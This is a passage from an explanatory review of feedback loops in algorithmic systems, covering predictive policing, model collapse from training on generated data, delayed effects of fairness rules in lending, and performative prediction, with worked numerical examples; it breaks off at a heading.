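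For many crimes, even equal weights overstate the role of patrols. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses make around 80 percent of crime reports, and police on the scene make about 6 percent. If discoveries made up 6 percent of the new balls in the Oakland example, the busiest area's long-run share would be about 57.1 percent, less than half a percentage point too high. Drug possession is different because it usually has no victim to call the police. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field experiment in Pittsburgh, draws the same distinction and warns of loops when police choose hot spots from records of victimless crime, over which officers have more discretion.

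### Throwing away the right records

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that discards discovered incidents in proportion to how often police patrol the area. In the urn, an officer who discovers a crime draws a second ball, and she adds the new one only if the second ball has the other colour. If *x* is the share of balls for area A, the chances of adding a ball are

area A: *x* × *λ*ᴬ × (1 − *x*)

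area B: (1 − *x*) × *λ*ᴮ × *x*

Both contain the factor *x*(1 − *x*), so new balls arrive in the ratio *λ*ᴬ to *λ*ᴮ, however uneven the patrols are.

For example, suppose police spend 90 days in area A and 10 in area B, and find a crime on one day in ten in each. They record nine incidents in A and one in B. On average, the rule keeps a tenth of A's incidents and nine-tenths of B's, which is 0.9 from each, so the corrected data show that the areas are equally dangerous. Residents' reports don't need to be thinned, because patrols don't generate them. In simulations with the correction, both the urn and the PredPol algorithm moved to around the right share. A police department could apply the correction without seeing the vendor's code, since it changes only the input data.

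The correction depends on several conditions. Both areas must get at least some patrols. If nearly all of them go to one area, the rule discards nearly everything discovered there, and the model learns slowly. The department must also know where its officers went, which may differ from where the software sent them. Finally, the rates at which patrols find crime and residents report it must match the true crime rates, and police presence must not change how much crime there is. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting is uneven. If it is, they say, the runaway feedback remains but their solution may not work.

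### What happened in real cities

This kind of loop runs only if forecasts change where police go, patrols change which crimes are recorded, and those records change later forecasts. Field studies have mostly examined one or two of these steps.

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had spare time on duty. Either PredPol's algorithm or a human crime analyst chose the boxes. Which one did so was picked at random each day, and the officers were not told. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

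Across the divisions, the ethnic mix of people arrested was about the same on the algorithm's days as on the analysts' days, and total arrests did not rise significantly on the algorithm's days. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, for instance from 102 to 208 in the Southwest division. The algorithm's boxes also contained more crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower. Black people accounted for about 49 percent of arrests in the analysts' boxes and 56 percent in the algorithm's. After allowing for differences between the divisions, the researchers found no statistically significant link between ethnicity and whether the analysts or the algorithm had drawn the map, though the number of arrests was small.

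The trial is good evidence that switching from these analysts to this algorithm did not make arrests much more skewed by ethnicity from one day to the next, but it is much weaker evidence about a feedback loop. Human analysts also rely on past crime records, so they could be part of a similar loop. Because the two methods alternated at random, any crimes police recorded on the algorithm's days were also in the city's records when the analysts drew their next maps. A bias that built up over months could therefore affect both methods and leave no difference between them. The researchers, who had ties to PredPol, say the result might not hold if the forecasts used arrests or crimes over which police have more discretion.

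The Markup (2021), a news organisation, examined 5.9 million forecasts that the company PredPol had made for 38 American police agencies and left exposed online. In 20 of the 38 jurisdictions, most white residents lived in areas that the software targeted less than the median or not at all. The same was true of Black residents in only four jurisdictions and of Latino residents in seven. At least one agency used the software for drug offences, against the company's advice. PredPol's chief executive replied that if the software targeted some areas more, it was because their residents reported more crime.

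A loop could produce this pattern, but so could biased historical records or real differences in crime. Distinguishing them would require data on where patrols went and what they found, and almost every department refused to provide it. Records from Plainfield, New Jersey, showed officers responding to fewer than 2 percent of the forecasts, though the records may be incomplete. In Los Angeles, the police commission's inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute at most of the forecast locations. The Markup obtained arrest data from 11 departments and found no strong correlation between forecasts and arrests. If police mostly ignore a forecast, it can't do much to change the next one. The missing patrol data would also make it hard to apply Ensign and colleagues' correction.

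### Biased reports without a loop

PredPol and other vendors have defended their systems by pointing out that the systems rely on victims' reports rather than arrests. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested how much this helps. They simulated crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using a survey that asked people in each district whether they had been victims of a crime and whether they had reported it to the police. They then fitted a PredPol-like model only to the reported crimes.

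Akpinar and colleagues used similar formulas to simulate crimes and to predict them, so that a badly chosen model would add as little error as possible. The predicted hot spots moved away from districts with a lot of crime and little reporting, towards districts with medium or high crime and more reporting.

This is a bias in the data rather than a feedback loop, since the simulation has no patrols that add crimes to the record. It could become part of a loop if patrols made residents more or less willing to call the police. Ensign and colleagues' correction would not fix the bias, because it removes some of the discovered crimes but does not change residents' reports. It is also unclear which groups the bias would hurt in another city. Akpinar and colleagues cite an American study in which victims reported 44 percent of assaults where both victim and offender were Black, compared with 25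 to 33 percent for other racial combinations.

### Patrols that lower the crime rate

The urn model also leaves out deterrence. If the sight of a patrol car prevents burglaries, a high forecast leads to fewer recorded burglaries and a lower forecast later. This balancing loop can also mislead, since a place may look safe only because the police are there.

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) uses a change in PredPol's settings to measure the effects of patrols. In November 2019, an American jurisdiction with more than a million people added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes that PredPol used to choose its boxes. PredPol kept calculating boxes the old way too, but stopped sending those to officers. This let Jabri compare the boxes officers saw before the change with similar boxes, calculated the same way, that were withheld from them afterward.

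Sending the boxes to officers reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 boxes. There was also suggestive evidence that recorded traffic incidents increased. Racial disparities in arrests grew, for serious violent crime because arrests of white people fell, and for traffic incidents seemingly because arrests of Black people rose.

Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on the type of crime used to make the forecasts, and that burglary records would tend to dampen the loop while traffic records would tend to amplify it. Jabri's study is the most direct field evidence that patrols change the data, which the Los Angeles trial and The Markup's audit could not establish. But it covers only part of the loop, because this jurisdiction did not use traffic incidents to choose boxes. The extra traffic incidents therefore had no direct effect on later forecasts.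 A department that did use traffic incidents or drug offences would be at greater risk of the spiral in Lum and Isaac's second simulation.

### Older methods can have the same loop

Police concentrated patrols on crime hot spots long before PredPol. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's algorithm with simple maps of crime density, using records from Baltimore. It simulated 300 days with either 40 or 400 officers. Each officer had a 50 percent chance of detecting any given crime in the neighbourhood, and in half of the eight scenarios residents also reported 40 percent of crimes.

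Both methods produced feedback loops. PredPol was on average the most accurate method in seven of the eight scenarios, and in five of them it had the smallest gap in average police share between Black and white neighbourhoods. But Semsar and colleagues warn that its bias grew quickly, so the comparison might change over a longer period. In some cases the bias was towards extra policing of white neighbourhoods, the reverse of what Lum and Isaac found in Oakland.

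The simulation leaves out deterrence, so it can't predict what would happen on Baltimore's streets, but it does weaken the case for blaming the loop on machine learning. A pin map can create the same loop if police patrol around the pins and add a new one for every crime they find. Removing the software would not help much if analysts kept using the same records in the same way.

Semsar and colleagues also describe a 2022 study by Chapman and colleagues that used artificial crimes scattered at random. Hot spots formed under PredPol's algorithm within 48 simulated days, but did not form when newly discovered crimes were kept out of the data. Chapman and colleagues attributed the hot spots to the model. Semsar and colleagues reply that removing the feedback changed the data rather than the model, and that only ten regions could receive patrols anyway. The urn supports their reply because it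 also turns chance differences into lasting ones, even though it contains no theory of crime.

### Models that learn from other models

Generative models create a similar loop on the web. People publish text and images that these models produced, and developers collect web pages to train new models. This loop adds artificial examples to the record, whereas police patrols affect which part of the world gets recorded.

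*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) studies when adding a model's outputs to its training data amplifies a bias. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 captions for blurry photographs of someone cooking, and 60 percent of them say the cook is a woman. A model captions another 1,000 such photographs, and its captions join the dataset. If the model always gives the more likely answer, it writes "woman" every time, and the share rises to 80 percent. After another round, it is 87 percent. If the model instead answers "woman" 60 percent of the time, the share stays at about 60 percent.

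Taori and Hashimoto found the same difference in experiments on image classification, on labelling the roles of people in pictures, and on text generation. Bias was more stable when a model's outputs resembled random samples from its training data. But producing such outputs conflicts with maximizing accuracy. If most of the cooks in a set of photographs are women, always guessing "woman" gives the most correct answers but distorts the dataset.

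Sampling does not protect a dataset if artificial examples replace the real ones. Suppose a researcher draws 100 samples from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance *σ*² and fits a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. The researcher then discards the samples, draws 100 new ones from the fitted distribution, and repeats the process.

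The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. It tends to be slightly too small, because the samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. On average, it is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the variance of the distribution they came from, which is 0.99 for 100 samples. After 100 generations the expected variance is

0.99¹⁰⁰ × *σ*² ≈ 0.37*σ*²

Most runs do worse than this. The median run keeps only about 13 percent of the variance, and a few runs that keep much more raise the average. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 would make each variance estimate correct on average and keep the expected variance at *σ*², but the median run would still fall to about 36 percent after 100 generations. Random errors accumulate because nothing pulls the estimates back towards the original data. The mean also drifts. With maximum likelihood, its expected squared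 distance from the true mean reaches 0.63*σ*² after 100 generations, so the variance lost within runs reappears as variance between their means.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this process model collapse. Rare cases disappear first, because a finite sample often contains none of them and the next model cannot learn them. Later the whole distribution narrows until it has little in common with the original. The researchers also trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained a second on the first model's output, and continued for several generations. The models got worse, and some of the later text was repetitive nonsense. The decline was much smaller when each generation kept a random 10 percent of the original data.

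### Does the real data stay?

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new web pages don't replace the old ones. They compared models trained on data that is replaced in each generation with models trained on data that accumulates, so that new artificial examples join the real ones and all the earlier artificial ones. For linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship, they proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if data is replaced, but never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first generation's error if data accumulates. Their experiments with language models, molecular structures and images of faces followed the same pattern.

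The bell curve shows why. If every generation fits all the samples so far, generation *k* has 100*k* samples, and its expected variance is smaller than the previous generation's by a factor of

1 − 1/(100*k*²)

The losses shrink so quickly that about 98.4 percent of the variance remains, no matter how many generations follow. By the hundredth generation, only one sample in a hundred is real, but the real samples stay in the data, and each new batch is a smaller share of the total.

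Training on all the accumulated data becomes more demanding with each model, because the hundredth model trains on a hundred times as much data as the first. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when developers limit training to a fixed-size sample of the accumulated pool. Errors were higher than with full accumulation, but they seemed to level off instead of growing without limit.

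*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, shows in a theoretical model that adding more data can stop improving performance even when only 1 percent of the data is artificial. This does not contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because Dohmatob and colleagues count a model as collapsed if its error stops falling, even if it does not get worse with each generation. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight different definitions of model collapse in the research literature, some of which conflict.

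As of 2026, the mathematical results on both sides still hold because they rest on different assumptions. Repeatedly replacing real data with a model's unfiltered output damages the models trained on it, and keeping the real data prevents the worst of the damage. It is unclear which assumptions better match how developers build datasets. Most old web pages remain available, which supports the assumption that data accumulates. But a model that has to learn about recent events needs recent text, and old pages can't replace it if artificial text crowds out what people write about those events.

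In the bell-curve example, each generation also learns from a random sample of the previous one's output. In practice, people choose which outputs to publish, and developers filter their data, check answers to mathematical problems, or favour responses that users rated highly. A good filter adds information that the earlier model lacked, but one that favours typical-looking text could remove rare cases faster than random sampling does.

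## Loops through the people being judged

Retraining on skewed records changes what a lender knows about its applicants. The lender's loans also change the applicants themselves, so a rule meant to protect a group can leave that group worse off.

### What a loan does to a credit score

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models one round of lending to two groups. Each person has a credit score, and people with higher scores are more likely to repay. The bank lends to everyone above a cut-off, which may differ between the groups. Borrowers who repay gain points, borrowers who default lose them, and people the bank turns away keep their scores.

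In their simulation, a repayment adds 75 points and a default removes 150. The expected change for a borrower is therefore

75*p* − 150(1 − *p*) = 225*p* − 150

which is positive only if *p* is above two-thirds. The bank has a different break-even point. If it loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, its expected profit, counted in repaid loans, is

*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4

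which is positive only if *p* is above 80 percent. Someone with a 75 percent chance of repaying would gain from a loan on average but won't get one. Someone with a 60 percent chance would lose 15 points on average.

Liu and colleagues assume that the bank is always more cautious than the borrower, because it loses the amount it lent if the borrower defaults and earns only interest if the borrower repays. Under that assumption, a bank that only maximises profit never lowers a group's average score.

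They calculate the effect on a whole group by taking the expected change at each score, weighting it by how many people have that score and how likely the bank is to lend to them, and adding up the results. Plotting this total against the group's acceptance rate gives what they call the outcome curve. The curve's shape can be seen in an invented group, A, which has 100 people in five sets of 20. The bank lends to the most reliable set first.

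| Acceptance rate in A | Repayment chance of the last 20 accepted | Average score change in A | Bank's profit from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 | 10 |
| 40% | 70% | +12 | 0 |
| 60% | 50% | +4.5 | −30 |
| 80% | 30% | −12 | −80 |
| 100% | 10% | −37.5 | −150 |

The curve peaks where the next borrower's chance of repayment drops below two-thirds. Liu and colleagues call it "active harm" when a group's average score falls, as it does here when the bank lends to 80 percent, and "relative harm" when the group does worse than it would if the bank simply maximised profit. Lending to 60 percent does relative harm, because A's average score still rises, but by less than if the bank had ignored fairness and lent to only 20 percent.

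### When equal acceptance rates backfire

One common fairness criterion, demographic parity, requires the bank to accept the same share of each group. Suppose that in group B, 80 people in every 100 have a 95 percent chance of repaying and the other 20 have a 50 percent chance. Without a fairness rule, the bank lends to 20 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B. Demographic parity makes it choose a single acceptance rate for both groups, which depends on how large each group is.

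If the groups are the same size, raising the common rate from 20 to 40 percent loses the bank 10 in group A and earns it 15 in group B, so the bank raises the rate. The next increase would lose 30 in A and earn another 15 in B, so the bank stops at 40 percent. A's average gain rises from 10.5 points to 12, but half of the reliable borrowers in B lose their loans.

If B is four times as large as A, each step up to 80 percent earns 60 in B, which outweighs even the loss of 50 on the fourth set of borrowers in A. The bank settles on 80 percent, and A's average score falls by 12 points. The harm is worse when A is a small minority, because the bank can then afford to make bad loans in A to keep its good customers in B.

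Equality of opportunity instead requires the bank to accept the same share of the people in each group who would repay. In the four-to-one case, the bank would accept 84 percent of them in both groups, which means lending to 60 percent of A. A's average score would rise by 4.5 points. This avoids active harm, though A still does worse than under profit maximisation.

Equality of opportunity can also lead a bank to lend too little. Suppose that 30 of every 100 people in A have a 95 percent chance of repaying and the rest have a 5 percent chance. By lending only to those 30, the bank reaches 89 percent of the people in A who would repay. It may reach a much lower share in B if reliable borrowers there are mixed in with many middling ones whom it refuses. The bank may then equalize the two shares by refusing good borrowers in A. Liu and colleagues found that either criterion can help in settings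 where the other harms.

They also ran the comparison on a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, using the score distributions and repayment rates of white and Black people. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, equal acceptance rates lowered the average score of the Black group, while equality of opportunity raised it by about as much as profit maximisation did. When a default cost ten times the profit, none of the rules lowered it. The bank then breaks even only if a borrower has about a 91 percent chance of repaying, so under equal acceptance rates it accepts a smaller share of both groups.

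Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the acceptance rate that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most within a limit on lost profit. In the invented example, lending to 40 percent of group A would cost the bank 10 and produce the largest gain in average score. In the four-to-one case, equal acceptance rates would cost the bank 90 on loans to group A and lower the group's scores.

The result gives less reason to reject fairness rules if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group. Such a bank already lends the group too little, so a rule that pushes it to lend more is more likely to bring lending closer to the level that helps the group most than to push it past that level.

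### Users who leave

In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto and colleagues (2018) studied users who leave because a model serves them badly, as non-native speakers may do with voice assistants. They showed that training a model to minimise its average error can widen a gap between groups over time, and can even make an initially fair model unfair.

In a small invented example, a speech recogniser has one setting between 0 and 1. It works perfectly for Group 1 at 0 and for Group 2 at 1. Its error for each group is the squared distance between the setting and that group's ideal. If Group 2 is a share *s* of users, the setting with the lowest average error is *s*, which gives Group 1 an error of *s*² and Group 2 an error of (1 − *s*)². After each round, the fraction of each group that leaves equals its error, and 100 new people join each group.

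With 400 users in each group, the setting is 0.5. A quarter of each group leaves, 100 new users replace them in each group, and the sizes stay the same. But if Group 1 has 404 users and Group 2 has 396, the setting moves slightly towards Group 1, slightly more of Group 2 leaves, and the next setting moves further. After 10 rounds the groups have 438 and 364 users, and after 20 rounds they have 753 and 185. The equal split is an unstable equilibrium, because any small imbalance grows by about a quarter each round.

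The company could instead minimise the error of whichever group it serves worse. The setting would then stay at 0.5, and the imbalance would shrink by a quarter each round. However, the average error would be higher. When Group 2 is a fifth of the users, it would be 0.25 instead of 0.16.

Unlike that rule, Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy, distributionally robust optimisation, doesn't require the company to know who belongs to which group. It minimises the worst average error over all mixtures of users close to the observed one, which gives more weight to anyone the model serves badly. In their test on text autocompletion, it made minority users more satisfied. But it also gives more weight to mislabelled examples, since those produce large errors too.

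### Several rounds of lending

Averages over one round can hide what happens to individuals later. If a borrower has a 90 percent chance of repaying each loan, there is a 41 percent chance that she defaults at least once in five rounds. A default lowers her score by 150 points. If that puts her below the cut-off, and refusals leave scores unchanged, she will be refused every later loan, even if she would now repay reliably.

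In *Fairness is not static*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) simulated lending over many rounds. According to *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026), the simulations showed that one-step analysis fails to predict long-term behaviour even with two groups and a fixed pool of applicants. A lender that followed equality of opportunity harmed the disadvantaged group in the long run, while a lender that only maximised profit did not. This result weakens the impression from Liu and colleagues' credit data that equality of opportunity is the less harmful rule.

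Palit and colleagues replaced the fixed pool with one that changes in response to lending. Their simulator, Eutopia, has 12,000 men and 12,000 women with characteristics based on a standard dataset of American incomes. A borrower who repays becomes richer. People apply more often if their group is wealthy or has recently received loans, so a group that keeps getting refusals gradually stops applying. The lender is a reinforcement learner that takes this response into account. The table shows the results under four objectives.

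| What the lender maximises | Profit (millions) | Wealth gap | Men's wealth gain divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal acceptance of people who would repay | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Profit, with a penalty for the wealth gap | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |
| Profit plus the wealth of the poorer group | 1.27 | 3,082 | 0.10 |

Equality of opportunity produced nearly the same results as ignoring fairness. The lender equalised acceptance among creditworthy applicants early on, after which the penalty no longer affected it. But men started out wealthier and applied more, and they ended up with four times as many loans per person as women. The rule covered only applicants, so it did not help women who had stopped applying. The share of women who received a loan in a given period peaked at 5 to 7 percent and then fell to 1.8 percent.

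Palit and colleagues conclude that fairness rules should target outcomes. Their own results don't fully support this, since the rule in the last row also targets an outcome and overshot so far that women's wealth grew about ten times as fast as men's. They also say that equality of opportunity reproduces the harm Liu and colleagues found, but the mechanism is different. A default in Eutopia leaves a borrower's wealth unchanged, so nobody can become poorer by borrowing, and the gap grows because one group gets more loans than the other. In Liu and colleagues' model, the harm comes from loans that people can't repay.

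### Gaming the score and earning it

When applicants respond on purpose, who bears the cost depends on whether they game their scores or really improve.

Suppose a lender's cut-off is 700 and a loan is worth $300 to any applicant. A credit-repair trick adds points without making anyone more likely to repay. It costs $5 a point in Group 1 and $10 a point in Group 2, perhaps because Group 1 has better advisers. People in Group 1 will use the trick if their score without it is at least 640, and people in Group 2 if theirs is at least 670. At first the lender bears the loss, because it lends to people who don't qualify.

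The lender may respond by raising the cut-off to 760. Loans in Group 1 again go only to people with an honest score of 700 or more, but some of them now spend up to $300 inflating their scores. In Group 2, someone with an honest score of 710 would have to spend $500 to get a loan worth $300, so she gives up. This moves the cost from the lender to qualified applicants, especially those in the group for which gaming is more expensive. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, cite work by Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan on unequal costs of manipulation and by Milli and colleagues on the burden that defences against it impose.

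If applicants really become safer borrowers, the lender has no reason to raise the cut-off. But applicants still pay for the improvement, which people with little spare income may find harder to afford.

Penn and Patty model real improvement as a choice. A person can comply with some requirement, such as paying taxes in full, at a private cost *c*. The institution sees only a noisy signal of whether she did. If a favourable decision is worth *r* to her, she complies when

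*c* ≤ *r* × (TPR − FPR)

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the chance of a favourable decision for someone who complies, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the chance for someone who doesn't. If *r* is $1,000 and the rates are 80 and 30 percent, everyone whose cost is at most $500 complies. If the institution gets worse at telling people apart and the false positive rate rises to 60 percent, only people with costs up to $200 do. An inaccurate system therefore discourages the behaviour it is supposed to reward.

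This changes a well-known conclusion about fairness. In 2016 and 2017, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, and separately Chouldechova, showed that two attractive criteria usually conflict. Error-rate balance requires both groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, while predictive parity requires a favourable decision to be equally likely to be correct in both. Suppose the true positive rate is 80 percent and the false positive rate is 20 percent in both groups, but half of the first group complies and only a fifth of the second does. A favourable decision is then correct 80 percent of the time in the first group and 50 percent in the second.

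The conflict disappears if both groups comply equally often, and Penn and Patty show that an institution can achieve this by changing what a decision is worth. In one example, the cost of complying follows a bell curve in each group, with the same spread but an average one unit higher in group Y than in group X. If TPR exceeds FPR by 0.5 and both groups are offered a reward of 2, 84 percent of X comply but only 50 percent of Y do. To get 84 percent of Y to comply, the institution has to offer that group a reward of 4.

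Satisfying both statistical criteria can mean attaching different consequences to the same decision for different groups. Penn and Patty prove that this is unavoidable when compliance is harder for one group across the board, in the sense that fewer of its members can comply at any given level of difficulty. In other cases, equal rewards can satisfy both criteria, though sometimes only by discouraging compliance. The result applies only to behaviour that people can still change, so it doesn't help a defendant whose risk score depends on past convictions.

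### When the fairer rule also costs less

A lender that compares policies on old data usually finds that a fairer policy is less profitable. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study when this stops being true, given that each policy changes the people it applies to. They extend Liu and colleagues' model by applying the same policy to the same people again after their scores have changed.

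Lending to an applicant with exactly an 80 percent chance of repaying earns the bank nothing on average. If repaying would raise her chance to 88 percent, a second loan would then have an expected profit of 5 × 0.88 − 4 = 0.4. If she defaults, she falls below the cut-off and the bank refuses her at no cost. The first loan is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 to the bank in the next round, while refusing her is worth nothing. The same reasoning holds for people slightly below 80 percent, whom the bank would have refused on the old data. A lender planning over two rounds would have noticed this.

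Valdrighi and colleagues prove that giving fairness little or no weight harms both sides if such marginal applicants from the disadvantaged group cause the decision-maker smaller losses after being accepted than after being refused. For a lender whose only costs come from the loans it makes, this condition holds if repayment improves a borrower's chances. The result uses a Rawlsian idea of fairness, named after the philosopher John Rawls, which tries to help the worse-off group and never lowers anyone's acceptance rate.

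An egalitarian rule can also close the gap between the groups by refusing more people in the better-off group. The bank then loses borrowers from that group who would barely have qualified, so the fairer policy is worthwhile only if its gains in the disadvantaged group are larger than this loss. The policy must also not overshoot and leave the other group worse off.

They tested this on the same 2003 credit data, with the same 75-point gain and 150-point loss. Under the Rawlsian rule, if a policy gave fairness a weight below about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, switching to a fairer policy made somebody better off without making anyone worse off. That fairer policy lowered the cut-off for Black applicants from about 655 to 580 and left the cut-off for white applicants unchanged. Under the egalitarian rule, the bank did best by ignoring fairness, because the rule raised the cut-off for white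 applicants, who were 88 percent of the population.

The comparison covers only the round after scores have changed. It leaves out the money the bank loses in the first round on people well below its break-even point, so the fairer policy might still cost the bank money over both rounds.

A decision-maker can also benefit from harm to the people it judges. Suppose an employer cares about accuracy, and so counts rejecting a good applicant as an error. If an applicant has a 50 percent chance of succeeding, the employer has an even chance of being right whether it hires or rejects her. If it hires her, she fails, and her chance next time drops to 20 percent, then rejecting her will be right 80 percent of the time, so the employer's accuracy improves because she has become less qualified.

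Valdrighi and colleagues produced this effect by simulating lending in which scores could fall after a default but never rise. As the weight on fairness increased, Black applicants' average chance of repayment fell and the lender's accuracy improved. The lender's results did not improve when measured only by profits and losses on actual loans.

### How much depends on assumed dynamics

These conclusions depend on how people respond, which the modellers have mostly assumed. The 2003 data contain scores and repayment rates, but the score changes of 75 and 150 points are assumed. In the invented example, lending to 80 percent of group A lowered its average score by 12 points. If a default removed 75 points instead of 150, the same loans would raise the average by 12 points.

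Assumptions about people who don't get a loan matter just as much. Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged, though they note that in reality a refused application may lower it slightly. In the main experiments by Valdrighi and colleagues, a refusal lowers the score by 50 points. A loan then gives an applicant a better expected score than a refusal if their chance of repaying is above 44 percent, compared with 67 percent in the original model. Many loans that would count as harmful in the first paper would therefore count as helpful in the second.

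Liu and colleagues claim that nobody can foresee the effect of a fairness rule without a model of delayed outcomes, and they can reply that a result which flips when one number changes supports this. A regulator who requires equal acceptance rates to help the disadvantaged group is also making an assumption about how people respond, but an unstated one. This reply defends their claim better than it defends any particular recommendation, such as Palit and colleagues' preference for penalising the wealth gap.

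Palit and colleagues add that the right data are hard to get. Standard credit datasets record what happened under a single lending rule, so they can't show how applicants would respond to another. Testing rules expected to harm a protected group would be unethical and probably illegal. They propose simulation instead. Simulation is useful for comparing rules under stated assumptions, but a lender can't use it to find out which assumptions are true of its own customers.

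*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a method, ELF, that doesn't need an assumed model. It uses records of what happened to people after past decisions, such as their savings rate two years after a loan application, and reweights them to estimate the effect of a new policy. If the old policy approved 20 percent of applicants with certain characteristics and the new one would approve 60 percent, each approved applicant's outcome counts three times and each refused applicant's outcome counts half. ELF returns a new policy only if the data show, at a chosen confidence level, that the protected group's average outcome will meet a target. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

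The guarantee holds only if the world has not changed since the records began. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem when an outcome takes years to appear, because the data are old by the time they are complete.

The old policy must also have had some chance of making every decision that the new one might make. Because of selective labels, a lender with a strict cut-off has no record of what loans do to people below it. It could find out by lending to some of them at random, which costs little just below the cut-off. At a 79 percent chance of repayment, the bank in the earlier example loses a twentieth of one repaid loan's profit per loan. At a 30 percent chance, it loses 2.5 times that profit, and the borrower loses 82.5 points on average if the assumed figures are right. Lending to these riskier borrowers made equal acceptance rates harmful in the example, so collecting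 the evidence needed to settle whether such a policy is harmful would also do the most harm to both the bank and the borrowers.

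## Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that considers an applicant risky may charge her a higher interest rate, and the larger payments make her more likely to default. Suppose the bank charges the higher rate to anyone whose predicted chance of default is 15 percent or more, and that in one group of applicants, 10 percent would default at the ordinary rate and 20 percent at the higher one. If the model predicts 20 percent for this group, they pay the higher rate and 20 percent default. If it predicts 10 percent, they pay the ordinary rate and 10 percent default. The bank's records will therefore match whichever of the two predictions the model makes.

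In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) begin with a similar example of a bank. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it concerns, as forecasts of traffic and stock prices do. Their theory doesn't depend on why people respond, so it covers both borrowers who can't keep up with their payments and applicants who alter their details to get a loan.

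### Stable models and optimal models

Let *θ* stand for the adjustable numbers that define a model, such as the weight a credit model gives to income. *D*(*θ*) is the population of people and outcomes that results from using that model. The loss ℓ(*Z*; *θ*) measures how badly the model does on a single case *Z*, for instance by squaring the difference between the prediction and the outcome. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the population it produces:

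PR(*θ*) = average of ℓ(*Z*; *θ*) over cases *Z* from *D*(*θ*)

The model appears twice in this formula because it both makes the predictions and shapes the data. A test on old records measures only how well the model predicts.

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that the stable model produces. If the bank retrains on that data, it gets the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, where each model's risk is measured on the data that model would produce. In symbols, a stable model *θ*ₛ minimises the average of ℓ(*Z*; *θ*) over the fixed population *D*(*θ*ₛ), while an optimal model minimises it over *D*(*θ*), which changes with *θ*.

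Both of the bank's predictions are stable. With squared error, the performative risk is 0.09 for predicting 10 percent and 0.16 for predicting 20 percent, so only the lower prediction is optimal. In this example, the optimal prediction also happens to be better for the borrowers.

### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin marked *X* = +1 or *X* = −1. The forecaster's stated chance of heads is ½ + *θX*, and the true chance is

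½ + *μX* + *εθX*

Here *μ* is the effect of the mark itself and *ε* is how strongly the coin responds to the forecast. Suppose both are 0.2. If the forecaster forecasts a 50 percent chance of heads for every coin, those marked +1 land heads 70 percent of the time and those marked −1 land heads 30 percent of the time.

A forecaster who learned from these flips would set *θ* to 0.2 and announce 70 percent for a +1 coin. The announcement raises the true chance to 74 percent. Retraining moves the forecast to 74 percent, which raises the chance to 74.8 percent, and the two soon meet at 75 percent. In general the static solution is *μ*, the stable one is *μ*/(1 − *ε*), and the optimal one is *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*). The performative risk works out as

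PR(*θ*) = ¼ − 2*μθ* + (1 − 2*ε*)*θ*²

| Model | *θ* | Forecast for a +1 coin | True chance of heads | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The optimal model's forecast is the furthest from the true chance, but it has the lowest performative risk because exaggerating the forecast makes the coin more predictable. Performative risk is the sum of the coin's own randomness and the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance. Moving from the stable model to the optimal one reduces the randomness from 0.1875 to 0.1789 and raises the squared gap from 0 to only 0.0044.

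If heads means that a borrower repays, the optimal model makes people with good records more likely to repay and people with bad records less likely. Those with bad records repay 30 percent of the time when everyone gets the same forecast, 25 percent under the stable model and 23.3 percent under the optimal one. A model's error rate can therefore fall because its forecasts change people's behavior, rather than because it models them better.

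The incentive reverses if forecasting one side of the coin more strongly makes that side less likely. With *ε* at −0.2, the stable solution is 0.167 and the optimal one is 0.143, so the best forecast is closer to even odds than an honest one.

### When retraining settles down

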